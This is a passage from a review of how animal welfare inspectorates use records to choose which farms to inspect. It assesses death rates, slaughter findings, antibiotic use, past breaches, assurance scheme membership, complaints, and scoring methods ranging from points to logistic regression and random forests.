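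Sandgren, Lindberg and Keeling (2009), in *Using a national dairy database to identify herds with poor welfare*, looked at more than lameness. Assessors visited 55 Swedish herds twice and recorded nine welfare measures, including dirt, thinness, injuries and difficulty in standing up. Thirteen herds counted as poor because they were among the worst 10% on at least two measures. The best set of signals for identifying these herds, chosen from 65 candidates, combined the deaths of cows, young stock and calves with two signs of poor fertility management: cows still being inseminated unusually late, and heifers not yet inseminated at 17 months.

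| Study and signal | Herds flagged | Problem herds caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otten and colleagues: cow deaths above 5.7% | 14 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 10 | 40% | 67% | 1.1 |
| Otten and colleagues: cow deaths above 3.6% | 26 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 16 | 100% | 47% | 1.5 |
| Sandgren and colleagues: deaths in four age groups | 16 of 55 | 8 of 13 | 8 | 62% | 81% | 2.1 |
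| Sandgren and colleagues: deaths and fertility | 20 of 55 | 10 of 13 | 10 | 77% | 76% | 2.1 |

A lift of 2 is useful, and the Swedish sets caught all three of the herds with the most problems. But the best set flagged 36% of the herds, and an inspectorate that can visit only 2% of farms needs a much stricter cut-off. In the Swedish data, cow deaths at the strictest level flagged about four herds, two of them poor. The hit rate is still around 50%, but 11 of the 13 poor herds would go unvisited. Otten and colleagues recommend that official schemes use optimised cut-offs like their 3.6%. That would suit a free advice service, but not an inspectorate, which could never visit two thirds of all herds.

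Both studies also chose their signals and cut-offs using the same herds they tested them on, which nearly always makes a test look more accurate than it is. The Swedish dairy industry turned the research into a web report for farmers, and Wallberg (2013), in *Association between animal-based measures and register-based welfare indicators in dairy cows*, checked the report against later farm assessments. The highest sensitivity she found was 73% and the highest specificity was 71%. This is a modest drop from the earlier results, but the herds had all received an advisory visit and were not a random sample.

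Using the same records to decide which farms are fine is riskier. Nyman, Lindberg and Sandgren (2011) returned to the 55 Swedish herds and counted a herd as good if it was not among the worst on any measure. Six signals from the records correctly identified 27 of the 28 good herds, but also wrongly identified 12 of the other 27 as good, including six of the 13 poor ones. An inspectorate that exempted herds on this basis would have exempted nearly half of the poor ones.

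In *Exploring the value of routinely collected herd data*, de Vries, Bokkers and colleagues examined which welfare problems these records could predict on Dutch farms. Lutz and colleagues summarise the results for 196 farms using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen farm with a problem ranks above a randomly chosen farm without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.94 for whether cows had at least two drinkers, but 0.57 for how readily they let a person approach. Deaths in the first 60 days after calving appeared in more of the models than any other kind of signal.

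Records are worse at predicting welfare as a whole. *Comparison of animal welfare indices in dairy herds* combined many kinds of record from 73 Danish herds into one index. Lutz and colleagues report that this index matched direct observations only when it covered the previous 180 days, not 90 or 365, and that the match was poor even then. In the 35 Swiss herds, Lutz and colleagues found few links between ten common signals and a full welfare assessment. Some of the strongest links were circular, because the assessment itself used death and milk records. A report for EFSA (2014), the EU's food safety agency, concluded that predicting the overall welfare of dairy herds from routine measures "does not seem realistic".

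An inspectorate may need to predict only serious neglect, not overall welfare. The Irish studies come closest to testing whether records can do this. Kelly and colleagues first traced the records of 18 cattle herds in which officials had found avoidable suffering, often with starving or dead animals. In the 12 cases with a clear date, the median herd sent 5% of its departing cattle to the knackery three years before officials uncovered the problem. The figure rose to 15% and then 17% over the next two years, and reached 22% in the year of discovery. Officials caused some of the last rise by having sick animals killed and forbidding burial, but that can't explain the earlier increase.

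Officials had nominated these herds, and there were no ordinary herds to compare them with. Kelly, More and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in *Validation of key indicators in cattle farms at high risk*, using records from 109,925 Irish herds. Knackery disposals, burials, late calf registrations and unexplained departures all differed significantly between the neglect cases and the rest, but none of these indicators, alone or in the combinations tested, was accurate enough for routine national use.

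The reason is probably that serious neglect is rare. Irish officials investigated 494 welfare incidents in eleven months of 2006 and 2007, when the country had well over 100,000 herds, so a base rate of 0.4% is a fair guess. Suppose a signal had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which is better than most of the results above. Among 110,000 herds, it would correctly flag 352 of the 440 with serious neglect and wrongly flag nearly 11,000 others. Only about 3% of the flagged herds would be real cases, so the signal would be a terrible basis for accusing anyone. But that 3% is almost eight times the base rate, so the signal would be well worth using to choose which farms to inspect.

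### What slaughterhouses find

Slaughterhouse records cover the animals that survive to slaughter, and they don't depend on the farmer's honesty. In Austria, inspectors enter a code for each finding. One code covers obvious welfare violations, which they mostly see while the animal is still alive. Others cover whole carcasses condemned for problems such as multiple abscesses, and single organs that are unfit to eat, such as lungs with pneumonia. The authority can then divide a farm's findings by the number of animals it sent, but if a farm sends only four cattle a year, one diseased lung raises the rate from 0% to 25%.

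Slaughterhouse findings should be good at revealing long-lasting problems, because scars and old infections remain visible after death. So far the evidence is disappointing, at least for dairy cows. In the Danish lameness study, the share of thin cows at slaughter identified herds with high lameness barely better than chance (AUC 0.53). A cut-off of 40% thin cows flagged nine herds, four of which had high lameness, giving a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 83%. The study's optimised cut-off of 10% caught nine of the ten herds with high lameness, but it flagged 33 of the 40 herds, 24 of them wrongly. A review by Lutz and colleagues found that no second study had confirmed any of the links between slaughterhouse data and particular welfare problems in dairy cows.

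Slaughter findings may be more promising for pigs, but the results are odd. Obenaus and colleagues built a model for Styria that combines these findings with many other records. In it, inflammation around the heart raised a farm's predicted risk, while inflammation of the abdominal lining lowered it. There is no obvious reason why the second disease would be a good sign, so this result is more likely to reflect chance or the way the disease was recorded than a real pattern in pigs.

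### Why low antibiotic use is ambiguous

Austrian veterinarians report the antibiotics they hand over to farmers. Analysts convert the amounts into standard daily doses and adjust them for herd size, so they can compare a farm of 30 cows with one of 300. In the Styrian model, cattle farms that used more antibiotics had a lower predicted risk, but pig farms that used more had a higher one, as one might expect if high use means sick animals and therefore poor welfare.

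Obenaus and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how farmers give antibiotics to the two species. Pigs often get them as a group, so high use may point to disease throughout the herd. Cattle usually get them one at a time, so a record of treatment suggests that somebody noticed and responded to a sick cow. The explanation for cattle is less certain because few cattle farms in the data had high use.

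A dairy farm with no recorded antibiotics may have healthy cows, or it may have cows with infected udders that the farmer hasn't had treated. In the Styrian data, a veterinarian may also have injected the cows directly, because the data cover only the medicines that farmers receive.

Other records can help tell these farms apart. Lutz and colleagues describe a Danish study of 73 dairy farms, 23 of which had either a sick animal outside a sick pen or an animal in need of euthanasia. Three things together predicted these breaches: uneven milk yields among young cows, high cell counts in the milk, and 25 or fewer veterinary treatments per 100 cows a year. High cell counts suggest infected udders, so few treatments on such a farm probably mean sick cows are going untreated. The same number of treatments would be reassuring on a farm with low cell counts and few deaths.

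An inspectorate that simply treated low use as a sign of good welfare would give some of its worst farms the lowest priority for inspection. Rewarding farms for low figures would also give farmers a reason to choose a veterinarian who doesn't report treatments, a risk Nyman and colleagues raise about Swedish disease records.

### What a low death rate can hide

Death records reveal welfare problems late. A cow may be lame for months before anyone puts her down, and her death then has to be recorded and processed. Obenaus and colleagues matched each inspection with death records from the previous year and antibiotic records from two years earlier. An inspection prompted by deaths can't help the animals that died, but it may still help the rest of the herd, because neglect often goes on for years. In the Irish cases, the knackery figures had nearly tripled two years before officials uncovered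 the problem, so a warning at that point would have come in time for most of the herd.

A more serious objection is that many kinds of suffering don't kill. A cow with sore legs on a hard floor can live about as long as one on deep straw, and a farmer can keep a frightened herd alive and productive. In the Swiss herds, none of the ten signals was linked to how comfortably the cows rested or how they behaved. Thomann and colleagues also found, across species, that records covered health, feeding and housing, but that assessing pain and natural behaviour mostly required a visit. An inspectorate that relied on deaths alone would keep returning to farms with disease problems and rarely learn about those with other welfare problems.

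Farmers can also hide deaths. Seven of the 12 dated Irish cases involved burial on the farm, which is illegal in Ireland without a licence, and seven involved cattle that nobody could trace. Kelly and colleagues report a belief that some farmers bury animals that died of neglect and then claim they were lost or stolen. A rendering plant's records would show nothing unusual for such a farm. A cattle register can reveal missing animals because each one has its own number. In Ireland, veterinarians who test herds for tuberculosis each year can compare the cattle present with those on the register, and officials investigate any that are missing. Pig farms that bury piglets face no equivalent check.

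Finally, a farmer can lower the death rate by sending sick or injured animals to slaughter early. In Ireland, as *Farmers Views on the Implementation of On-Farm Emergency Slaughter* explains, a badly injured cow that is otherwise healthy may be fit for people to eat. She counts as a death if the farmer has her euthanised, but may count as ordinary beef if a slaughterhouse takes her. If two herds of 200 cows each have 20 animals that will not recover, and one farmer has all 20 euthanised while the other sends 12 to slaughter, the herds' death rates will be 10% and 4%.

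The death rate is the same whether the second farmer spared the animals weeks of pain or put injured cows on a lorry to save money. Counting emergency slaughter together with deaths, as one Portuguese study did, removes most of the advantage of sending animals away. It doesn't help with a third farmer who leaves sick cows untreated in the barn, because that farm has the lowest death rate of the three until the cows die.

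## Do past violations, paperwork and scheme membership predict new violations?

Results from earlier inspections help to predict new breaches, though probably less than the published figures suggest. An inspector who has visited before may know that a farmer leaves sick cows untreated, even if the farm's death rate has stayed low for months. Membership of a private assurance scheme is a fairly good sign of compliance, while late paperwork is a weak sign of breaches. Complaints lead inspectors to some of the worst suffering, but only where somebody can see it.

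### Old breaches

Many causes of a breach persist after an inspector finds it. A cramped barn may stay cramped for decades if nobody can afford to rebuild it, and illness or lack of skill can last for years. *Are there risk factors commonly observed on Australian farms* notes that most breaches come from a chronic failure to meet animals' basic needs, not from malice. Kelly and colleagues studied 18 Irish cattle herds with serious welfare problems. Officials named poor management skills as part of the problem in five herds, and in five they thought the trouble had begun after the death of a parent. They also reported ill health, depression and a drinking problem among the keepers.

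Some breaches remain unfixed between inspections. In *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control* (2018), Lundmark Hedman, Hultgren and colleagues followed official cases on dairy farms in one Swedish county from the first visit to the last. The authority closed 30% of cases with breaches remaining, often because the inspector trusted the farmer to fix them and sometimes because staff were needed for more urgent cases. The next inspector to visit such a farm may record an old breach as a new one.

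On the other hand, farmers do correct faults, and farms change hands. A breach caused by the keeper's drinking should end when he sells the farm, but one caused by a cramped barn may continue under the new owner. An inspectorate therefore needs records on both the person and the site. Shared grazing land makes this harder, as one respondent pointed out in the *Summary of responses to the consultation* (2011) from Defra, the British government department for farming.

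The best figures on past breaches come from Great Britain. KilBride, Mason and colleagues (2012), in *Associations between membership of farm assurance and organic certification schemes and compliance*, explain the four grades that British inspectors use:

- A: the farm follows both the law and the official welfare code
- B: it follows the law but not the code
- C: it breaks the law, but the animals show no obvious suffering
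- D: there is evidence of unnecessary pain or distress

An earlier report on the same research, Defra's *Does membership of a Farm Assurance Scheme affect compliance with Animal Welfare*, compares inspection results with the worst grade from the previous three inspections. It gives odds, meaning the chance of a breach divided by the chance of no breach. The last column below shows them as percentages, assuming inspectors find a breach on 10% of visits to farms with only A grades. The figures are for livestock other than calves.

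| Worst earlier grade | Odds of a breach, compared with A | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% |
| B | 1.49 | 14% |
| C | 2.20 | 20% |
| D | 3.16 | 26% |

A farm with a D on its record is between two and three times as likely to have a breach as one with a clean record. A farm that inspectors had never visited had about 1.8 times the odds of a breach of a farm with an A that had been visited within the past year, which puts its risk between that of a farm with a clean record and that of a farm with a D.

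These odds probably exaggerate how well old breaches predict new ones, because the analysis did not separate visits by their purpose. If a follow-up visit finds that the farmer hasn't fixed a known fault, the breach appears twice in the data and looks like a successful prediction.

The same problem affects the closest figure to a repeat-violation rate. *Farm membership of voluntary welfare schemes results in better compliance* (Clark, Crump and colleagues, 2016) analysed 54,201 British inspections from 2007 to 2013, each covering one type of livestock on one farm. About three quarters of these livestock units had only one inspection in the seven years, and 5.4% of those inspections found a breach. Among units with two or more inspections, the figure works out at about 31%. But inspectors go back because they have found a breach, so the 31% includes first breaches as well as any later ones.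 A proper repeat rate would be the share of farms with a breach that have another at a later visit made for an unrelated reason, and neither British team reports it.

Finnish results suggest that many farms with a bad record recover. *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms* covers official inspections of 1,546 cattle farms and 362 pig farms from 2010 to 2015. Of these, 24.2% of the cattle farms and 27.9% of the pig farms were non-compliant. The authorities had picked about three quarters of the farms by risk, mostly because of earlier problems with welfare or with the marking and registration of animals. Even if every non-compliant farm was in this group, only about 32% of its cattle farms and 37% of its pig farms had a breach. Most of the others had either fixed their earlier welfare problems or had only had missing ear tags or registrations.

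An inspectorate can take a farm's improvement into account by giving recent inspections more weight, but the British risk model of 2007 did not. It scored each farm on its worst grade from up to three inspections in the past three years, with −100 points for an A, 0 for a B, 50 for a C and 100 for a D. Defra's *Consultation on reforming the GB Animal Welfare Inspection Regime* (2011) acknowledged that a farm with a D two years ago and two A grades since then scored the same as a farm with three Ds.

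The model's points were also oddly spaced. The step from A to B was twice as large as each of the others, although farms with either grade obey the law. In the Warwick data the steps are about equal, with each step from A to D multiplying the odds of a breach by between 1.4 and 1.5.

### Old barns and small herds

Inspectorates can also use some lasting causes of breaches, most obviously housing, as risk signals before a farm's first breach. In Finland, inspectors found breaches at 27.2% of cattle farms that tethered their animals for at least part of the year, mostly in old barns known as tie-stalls, compared with 17.5% of farms that kept all their cattle loose.

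Non-compliance was also more common on farms with fewer than 50 cattle (27.7%) than on those with more than 100 (19.8%). But nearly all new Finnish cattle barns are loose housing for larger herds, so small herds tend to be in old buildings. The Finnish researchers compared farms on one characteristic at a time, so their results can't separate the effect of herd size from that of barn age.

In the Swedish study, Lundmark Hedman and colleagues tested several characteristics together. The odds of a breach at an official inspection were 2.58 times as high with tie-stalls as with loose housing, while herd size made no significant difference. This suggests that the barn matters more than herd size, at least among herds as small as Sweden's, where the median was 45 cows. Sweden banned the construction of new tie-stall barns in 2007, so the remaining ones are getting older.

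For pigs, the type of production mattered more than the number of animals. Finnish inspectors found breaches on 34.9% of farms that both breed pigs and fatten them for slaughter, compared with 22.6% of farms that only fatten them and 20.3% of farms that only breed them. The researchers had no clear explanation for this.

They recommend focusing cattle inspections on small farms. That makes sense for finding as many breaches as possible, but much less for reaching as many animals as possible. At the rates above, ten visits to herds of 40 would on average reach about 110 cattle on non-compliant farms, while ten visits to herds of 120 would reach nearly 240. The kinds of breach also differed by farm size. Small farms more often neglected their animals' hooves, while large farms ran short of clean drinking water more often than medium-sized ones.

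Region strongly predicted non-compliance. The share of non-compliant cattle farms ranged from 12.3% in one Finnish region to 33.1% in another. For pig farms the range was 5.3% to 37.8%, although the lowest figure represents one farm out of 19. Regions differed mostly on the vaguer requirements, so part of the gap may come from some inspectors being stricter than others, but they also differed on the size of individual calf pens, which is easy to measure. If strictness does explain part of the gap, using region as a risk signal would send even more visits to the places where inspectors are strictest.

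### Late registrations

A farmer who can't keep up with a small routine task like registering calves may also be falling behind with feeding, bedding and caring for sick animals. The farmer's own illness, grief or overwork could be causing all of these problems.

In an Irish study by Kelly and colleagues, all 18 herds with serious welfare problems registered some calves after the 27-day limit during the years studied, compared with only 2.22% of keepers across Ireland in 2010. These figures are not quite comparable, because the study covered four years of records for most of the herds and nine for the others. But even if a random 2.22% of ordinary keepers were late each year, only about 9% would be late at least once in four years and 18% in nine.

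A bigger difficulty is that officials nominated the herds for the study, and in four of the 18 they had listed registration or paperwork among the problems, so the poor state of the registers is unsurprising. In the wider set of 494 Irish welfare incidents, only 17% of the owners had problems with identifying their animals, so by that measure a search for bad paperwork would have missed most of the cases.

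It would also produce many false alarms. The 2.22% amounts to about 2,600 keepers a year, and Ireland had roughly 500 welfare incidents a year. Even if every incident had involved a late-registering keeper, four out of five keepers on the list would have had no incident.

British data give even less support to the idea that poor paperwork is a sign of poor animal welfare. Clark and colleagues looked at farms that had also had subsidy inspections on matters other than welfare, most often the ear tags of cattle and sheep. The results of those inspections had no association with compliance at welfare inspections. This may be because more than half of the farms had broken at least one of the other rules, so a breach couldn't single out the few farmers who neglect their animals. Registering calves weeks late is much rarer, which may be why it looked more informative in Ireland.

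In 2011 the British government asked whether it should count illegal animal movements as a risk signal, but it dropped the idea after farmers' groups and others raised doubts. Respondents said that the rules were complicated, that large farms with many movements were bound to make mistakes, and that some older farmers were brilliant with animals but bad at paperwork.

Late registrations still seem worth using as one signal among several, particularly when they get worse from year to year or appear alongside rising deaths. They are too weak to justify a visit on their own.

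### Farm assurance in Britain

Many British farmers belong to private assurance schemes, such as Assured Dairy Farms or the organic schemes, which typically inspect each member once a year. A farm that doesn't meet a scheme's standards can lose its membership and, with it, access to some buyers.

The Warwick researchers tested whether members also obey welfare law by matching the membership lists of 15 schemes with official inspections from 2003 to 2008. After adjusting for factors such as the year, the country and the reason for the visit, they found that assurance scheme members' odds of a breach were 0.53 times those of other farms for cattle, 0.59 for sheep and 0.44 for poultry. The figure for pigs was 0.68, but that difference could have been due to chance.

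The gap was largest where inspectors picked farms at random from those claiming subsidies. They found a breach in 14 of 644 inspections of assured livestock (2.2%), but in 86 of 608 inspections of livestock outside the participating schemes (14.1%). These are raw figures, so other differences between the farms may explain some of the gap. The second group also includes members of schemes that supplied no data, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

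Clark and colleagues found the same pattern in a follow-up covering 2007 to 2013. About 90% of scheme members passed their welfare inspections, compared with about 80% of other farmers. Members of herd health schemes, who pay for disease tests or similar services, also did better, and farmers in two types of scheme did better than those in one.

Scheme membership predicted the most serious breaches less well than less serious ones. Farm assurance members got a C in 8.3% of inspections, less than half the 17.9% rate for other farms. They got a D, which means suffering, in 3.0% of inspections, only a third below the 4.5% rate for other farms. An inspectorate that cares mainly about severe suffering should therefore give membership less weight than the overall pass rates suggest.

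The schemes may not improve anything; careful farmers may just be more willing to join. The same question applies to Swedish organic dairy farms. Lundmark Hedman and colleagues found about half as many breaches per official case on these farms as on conventional ones. They suggest three possible reasons: people who volunteer for rules tend to keep them, organic farms get more inspections, and some of the organic rules are stricter. An earlier Swedish study found that organic farms did worse than conventional ones, so the advantage may not hold everywhere.

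Scheme membership can help an inspectorate choose which farms to visit even if joining a scheme doesn't make farmers more compliant. If members break the law half as often, inspectors will find more breaches by visiting other farms, whatever the reason for the difference. The reason does matter to a government that wants to push every farmer into a scheme. To find out whether joining changes behaviour, researchers would have to follow farms as they join and leave.

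The cause also matters if the membership changes. Suppose a region has 100 members with a 10% chance of a breach and 100 other farmers with a 20% chance. If 50 of the others join but don't change how they keep their animals, the members' average rises to 13%, and membership predicts breaches much less well. Some farmers already join because their buyers insist on it, and have called membership a "necessary evil", though few would join just to avoid an inspection that reaches about 1% of farms a year.

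The British government accepted scheme membership as a predictor. In June 2011 Defra proposed adding it to the model that picked subsidy claimants for welfare inspections. Members would get a lower risk score, but inspectors could still visit them because of a complaint, a bad record or the random draw. The random draw made up 20% of these inspections. No British paying agency had used the EU option of leaving members out of the risk-based sample.

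The most disputed question was whether membership should count for the whole farm when only some of its animals were assured, for example the cattle but not the sheep. Of the 32 organisations and individuals that replied, 19 wanted this and six did not. One objection was that farmers would get the benefit even for animals they had not invested in assuring. The Warwick researchers checked their data again and found that unassured animals on a partly assured farm had a lower risk than animals on a farm with no assurance. In October Defra announced that membership would count for the whole farm from 2012.

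Scheme membership was still part of the model in 2016, when Clark and colleagues recommended adding herd health schemes and giving extra credit for belonging to several types of scheme. At the end of 2023, England ended cross-compliance, the subsidy system that the model served, so this describes the 2010s and may not match current practice.

### Complaints and reports from staff

A complaint is a different kind of signal because somebody has usually seen the animals. In Britain, a veterinarian first assesses the complaint, which warrants a complaint visit if the animals may be suffering unnecessarily. From 2007 to 2013, inspectors found a breach in about 30% of inspections after complaints and suffering in 8.8%. In random inspections of subsidy claimants, they found a breach in 5% and suffering in six of 4,747. Complaint visits made up 13% of all inspections but 28% of those where inspectors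 found suffering.

The two groups of farms also differ because the random inspections covered only farmers who claimed subsidies, but the gap is so large that complaints are almost certainly worth following up. Complaints should also count for more than scheme membership. In the earlier Warwick data, inspectors following up complaints about assured farms found a breach 31.8% of the time, more than twice the rate for randomly chosen farms outside the schemes.

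About 70% of complaint inspections found no breach of the law. Some callers may have been mistaken or had a grudge against the farmer, and some farmers may have fixed the problem before the inspector arrived. Others may have been doing something that upsets passers-by but is legal.

The greater weakness of complaints is that passers-by can't see into closed buildings. Counting complaints without allowing for this would make farms near towns and paths look worse than they are, and isolated or enclosed farms look better.

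Farm workers could fill part of this gap. They see inside the buildings every day, and the large pig and poultry farms that the public sees least are also the most likely to employ staff. But workers who report an employer may lose their jobs, so an inspectorate that wants such reports has to protect the people who make them. Small family farms may have no employees who could report problems.

Visiting veterinarians also reach large farms more often. Finnish dairy farms that keep medicines for future use get four veterinary visits a year if they have 60 cows and one every second week if they have more than 300. The veterinarian may notice neglect long before an inspector would, but has a financial reason not to report a client.

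In 2004 Ireland set up an early warning system to reach the farmers this leaves out. It brings together the agriculture department, the main farmers' association, an animal charity and the health service. These organisations may hear about a bereavement or an illness before the animals begin to suffer. By 2011 nobody had measured how well the system worked, but officials found 1,552 animals already dead in the 494 incidents of 2006 and 2007, so it clearly missed many cases or caught them late.

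A farmer who works alone and keeps animals in a closed shed may go for years without anyone complaining. An inspectorate can reasonably raise a farm's priority after a complaint, but it shouldn't lower the priority of a farm like this one for having no complaints.

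## How are records turned into a list of visits?

Inspectorates combine several records into one score for each farm, because no single record is reliable enough to decide which farms to visit. They can add up points, fit a formula known as logistic regression, or have a computer build hundreds of decision trees. Recent research has focused most on the trees, but in a Swiss comparison they were hardly more accurate than logistic regression, and they are harder to explain to the farmer being visited.

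### From registers to scores

An inspectorate must first join registers that different offices built for different purposes. Switzerland keeps inspection results in one database, subsidies and farm structure in another, animal movements in a third and laboratory tests in a fourth. All four use the same identification numbers, so analysts can link a farm's subsidies to its cattle deaths.

Errors and gaps in the registers carry over into the list of visits. *Eläinten hyvinvoinnin valvonta 2025* (Mikkonen, Aro and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 20 turkey farms Finnish inspectors visited in 2025 had no turkeys. Finland shut down its outdated database of suspicion-based inspections in 2023, and the money for developing a replacement ran out. The Finnish Food Authority knows that municipal officials made 5,419 suspicion-based inspections in 2025, but not what kinds of fault they found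 or in which species. It expects this missing information to weaken its targeting.

The analysts then decide what the model should predict. In the Styrian study, a recorded deficiency or criminal complaint counted as positive. Obenaus and colleagues left out uninspected farms, because counting them as compliant would have trained the model to treat a lack of inspections as a sign of compliance.

Next, analysts pair each inspection result with data from before the visit, because an inspectorate has only those data when it chooses where to inspect. If later data are included, an error called leakage, the model can appear to predict a breach when it is only detecting the consequences. For example, cattle numbers may fall because the authority took the animals away.

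Fitting the model means finding the weights or rules that best match past results. A flexible model can match them too closely, fitting quirks of particular farms, so analysts reserve some farms for testing. Obenaus and colleagues fitted their model to 2,647 inspection results from 2,387 farms and tested it on 475 results from 421 others. They put all of each farm's results in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise the model could have scored well just by matching quirks of farms used to fit it.

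Once the model has passed its test, the inspectorate can apply it to every farm in the register and sort the farms by score.

### The top of the list or a weighted draw

The simplest way to use a ranking is to start at the top and stop when the visits run out. Finland does this for the risk-based part of its sample. Another option is a weighted draw, in which every farm can come up but riskier farms are more likely to:

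chance of a visit = number of visits × farm's risk ÷ sum of all farms' risks

In this invented example, an inspectorate has five farms and two visits.

| Farm | Predicted chance of a breach | Chance of a visit, top of the list | Chance of a visit, weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 100% | 60% |
| C | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| E | 5% | 0% | 10% |

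If the predictions are right, inspectors will find an average of 0.70 breaches in the two visits by choosing farms from the top of the list, 0.57 by using the weighted draw and 0.40 by using a plain lottery. The weighted draw therefore loses a little under half of the gain from targeting. But with it, no farmer can be sure of avoiding a visit, and the inspectorate can later use each farm's known chance of a visit to correct its statistics, which was impossible in Styria.

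A weighted draw also requires scores that are roughly in proportion to the real risks, whereas taking farms from the top of the list only requires the right order. If a model gives the top-ranked farm 80% instead of 40%, the order stays the same, but the farm becomes more likely to be drawn.

### Adding up points

Officials can create a points score without using statistics. They list the signals they consider important, assign points to each and add up each farm's points. For example, an inspectorate might give a cattle farm 3 points for an earlier breach, 2 if more than 5% of its adult cattle died last year, 1 if it has never had an inspection and 1 if it receives no welfare payment (a subsidy for farmers who commit to extra welfare measures).

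| Farm | Earlier breach | Never inspected | Adult deaths | No welfare payment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill farm | Yes | No | 2.0% | No | 3 |
| Lake farm | No | Yes | 6.0% | Yes | 4 |
| Valley farm | No | No | 4.9% | Yes | 1 |

Lake farm gets the first visit. Its owner could check the sum by hand and point out errors in the records, such as a dead cow that belonged to a neighbour.

One weakness of a points system is that its weights are guesses. Officials may know from experience that an earlier breach matters more than a missing subsidy, but not whether it matters three times as much. Cut-offs also exaggerate small differences. If Valley farm's death rate were 5.1% instead of 4.9%, its score would jump from 1 to 3. Points can also count the same problem more than once. A farmer who is too ill to cope may have dead cattle, late paperwork and no subsidy application, all for the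 same reason.

Simple rules are common. Britain's 2007 model gave points for past inspection grades. The Danish welfare control programme, as Otten and colleagues describe it, screens herds by applying cut-offs to data in national registers, and officials then visit some of the herds.

Finland used points to choose its welfare sample until 2023, when it switched to logistic regression, according to *Eläinten hyvinvoinnin valvonta 2023* by Ruokavirasto, the Finnish Food Authority. In 2024 it also stopped using points to choose subsidy checks. Ruokavirasto's *Eläinten hyvinvoinnin valvonta 2024* shows that inspectors found breaches on 45% of these targeted visits, up from 21% the year before. A new welfare law took effect in the same year, but random visits found slightly fewer breaches than in 2023, so the change of method probably explains much of the rise.

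### Logistic regression in Finland

Logistic regression also adds up weighted signals, but it estimates the weights from past inspections and turns the total into a probability:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a breach, p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each x is one of the farm's signals, either a number such as its death rate or a yes/no answer recorded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Each b is a weight, except b₀, which is the log of the odds for a farm whose signals are all 0. The software calculates the values of b that make the recorded results as likely as possible.

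Mikkonen and colleagues name the factors in the Finnish model but not their weights, so the weights here are invented: −2.2 for b₀, 1.1 for an earlier breach, 0.5 for never having been inspected, 0.5 for no welfare payment and 0.1 for each percentage point of adult deaths. Lake farm's total is −2.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = −0.6, which gives a 35% chance of a breach. The chance is 29% for Hill farm and 23% for Valley farm.

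The order is the same as with points, but the gaps are much smaller. Valley farm had a quarter of Lake farm's points, yet its predicted risk is about two thirds as high, because its death rate of 4.9% now adds to its predicted risk. A rise to 5.1% would increase that risk by only about a third of a percentage point. The weights are also fairly easy to interpret. A weight of 1.1 means that an earlier breach multiplies the odds by e^1.1, or about 3, all else equal.

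The Finnish analysts use a stepwise version, in which the software adds or removes factors one at a time and keeps those that are statistically significant. They repeat this every year. Eight factors for cattle farms appeared in the models for both 2024 and 2025:

- earlier breaches of welfare rules
- no earlier welfare inspection
- no welfare payment
- the number of animal species on the farm
- the number of cattle
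- the share of adult cattle that died on the farm
- the number of calves that died before the farmer tagged them
- bulls more than three years old

The other signals changed from year to year. The 2024 model included late reporting, native breeds, the number of sites and not being organic. By 2025 these had been replaced by imported animals, lean carcasses, poor results at some hygiene checks, a mix of dairy and suckler cows, and heifers that calved young. Some of this turnover is probably due to chance, so the eight signals that lasted deserve more trust. If analysts test 100 useless signals at the usual 5% significance level, about five will pass, and a different five may pass the next year.

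Young calving is a surprising sign of poor welfare, because herds with poor welfare in Sandgren and colleagues' Swedish study tended to inseminate their heifers late. Some Finnish heifers may get pregnant by accident on farms that keep an adult bull with the herd. The model would include young calving as a factor whether or not this explanation is right.

Counting the time since the last inspection also keeps the same farms from filling the top of the visit list every year. If a farm's score rises because nobody has inspected it, the score falls again after a clean visit.

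The method needs data from many past inspections. For pigs, a farm's earlier welfare record was the only significant factor, and the resulting selection did not work in 2025, probably because there was too little data. Finland chooses most of its poultry farms at random.

### Random forests in Switzerland

A decision tree sorts farms with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a farm takes part in an outdoor access programme and, if it doesn't, the next might be whether more than 4% of its cattle died. The questions continue until most farms in a group have the same result. Trees can detect combinations that a basic logistic regression misses, such as a death rate that matters only on farms with few workers.

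A single decision tree is unstable because replacing a few farms in the data can change every question in it. A random forest therefore grows many trees, each from a random selection of the farms and signals, and combines their predictions. *Investigating the use of machine learning algorithms to support risk-based animal welfare* (2024) describes a Swiss random forest model with 500 trees, which used 297 signals for cattle farms and 179 for pig farms.

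The forest predicts which farms are "at risk", a term the project's publications define in two ways. The 2023 overview by Thomann and colleagues describes these as farms that failed at least half of the points on the inspector's checklist. The 2024 paper gives a more detailed definition, based on the share of a farm's inspections that found a breach, with less weight for older and announced visits. A farm with one inspection and one minor fault would be at risk under the second definition but not the first. About 3.9% of 36,904 cattle farms and 4.5% of 2,432 pig farms received the label.

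The forest's median sensitivity for cattle was 81.7%, meaning it flagged about four in five of the at-risk farms. Its precision, the share of flagged farms that really were at risk, was 11.5%. About 39 of every 1,000 cattle farms were at risk, so at these rates the forest would flag about 276 farms per 1,000, including 32 of the 39. The precision is about three times the 3.9% that a random choice would give. For pigs, the paper reports a sensitivity of 79.5% and a precision of 18%, about four times the random rate. The pig figures are less certain because each test included only about 22 at-risk farms.

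Accuracy, the share of all farms classified correctly, is close to useless for judging a model when breaches are rare. The forest's accuracy for cattle was 74%, while calling every farm compliant would score 96%.

A list of 28% of farms happens to suit Switzerland, where inspectors must visit every farm at least once in four years, but Austria would need a much shorter list. With a stricter cut-off, the cattle forest flagged about 6% of farms and reached a precision of 25%, more than six times the random rate. Its sensitivity was 40%, so it would miss 60% of the at-risk farms.

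All these figures come from old records. For each run, the researchers randomly assigned 70% of the farms to fitting, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, and they repeated this 1,000 times with a new random split each time. For cattle, the middle half of the runs had a sensitivity between 78% and 85%. The repetition shows how much the results vary with the split, but not how well the forest would predict next year's inspections. In 2023, Thomann and colleagues named field validation as the next step, and the 2024 paper reports none.

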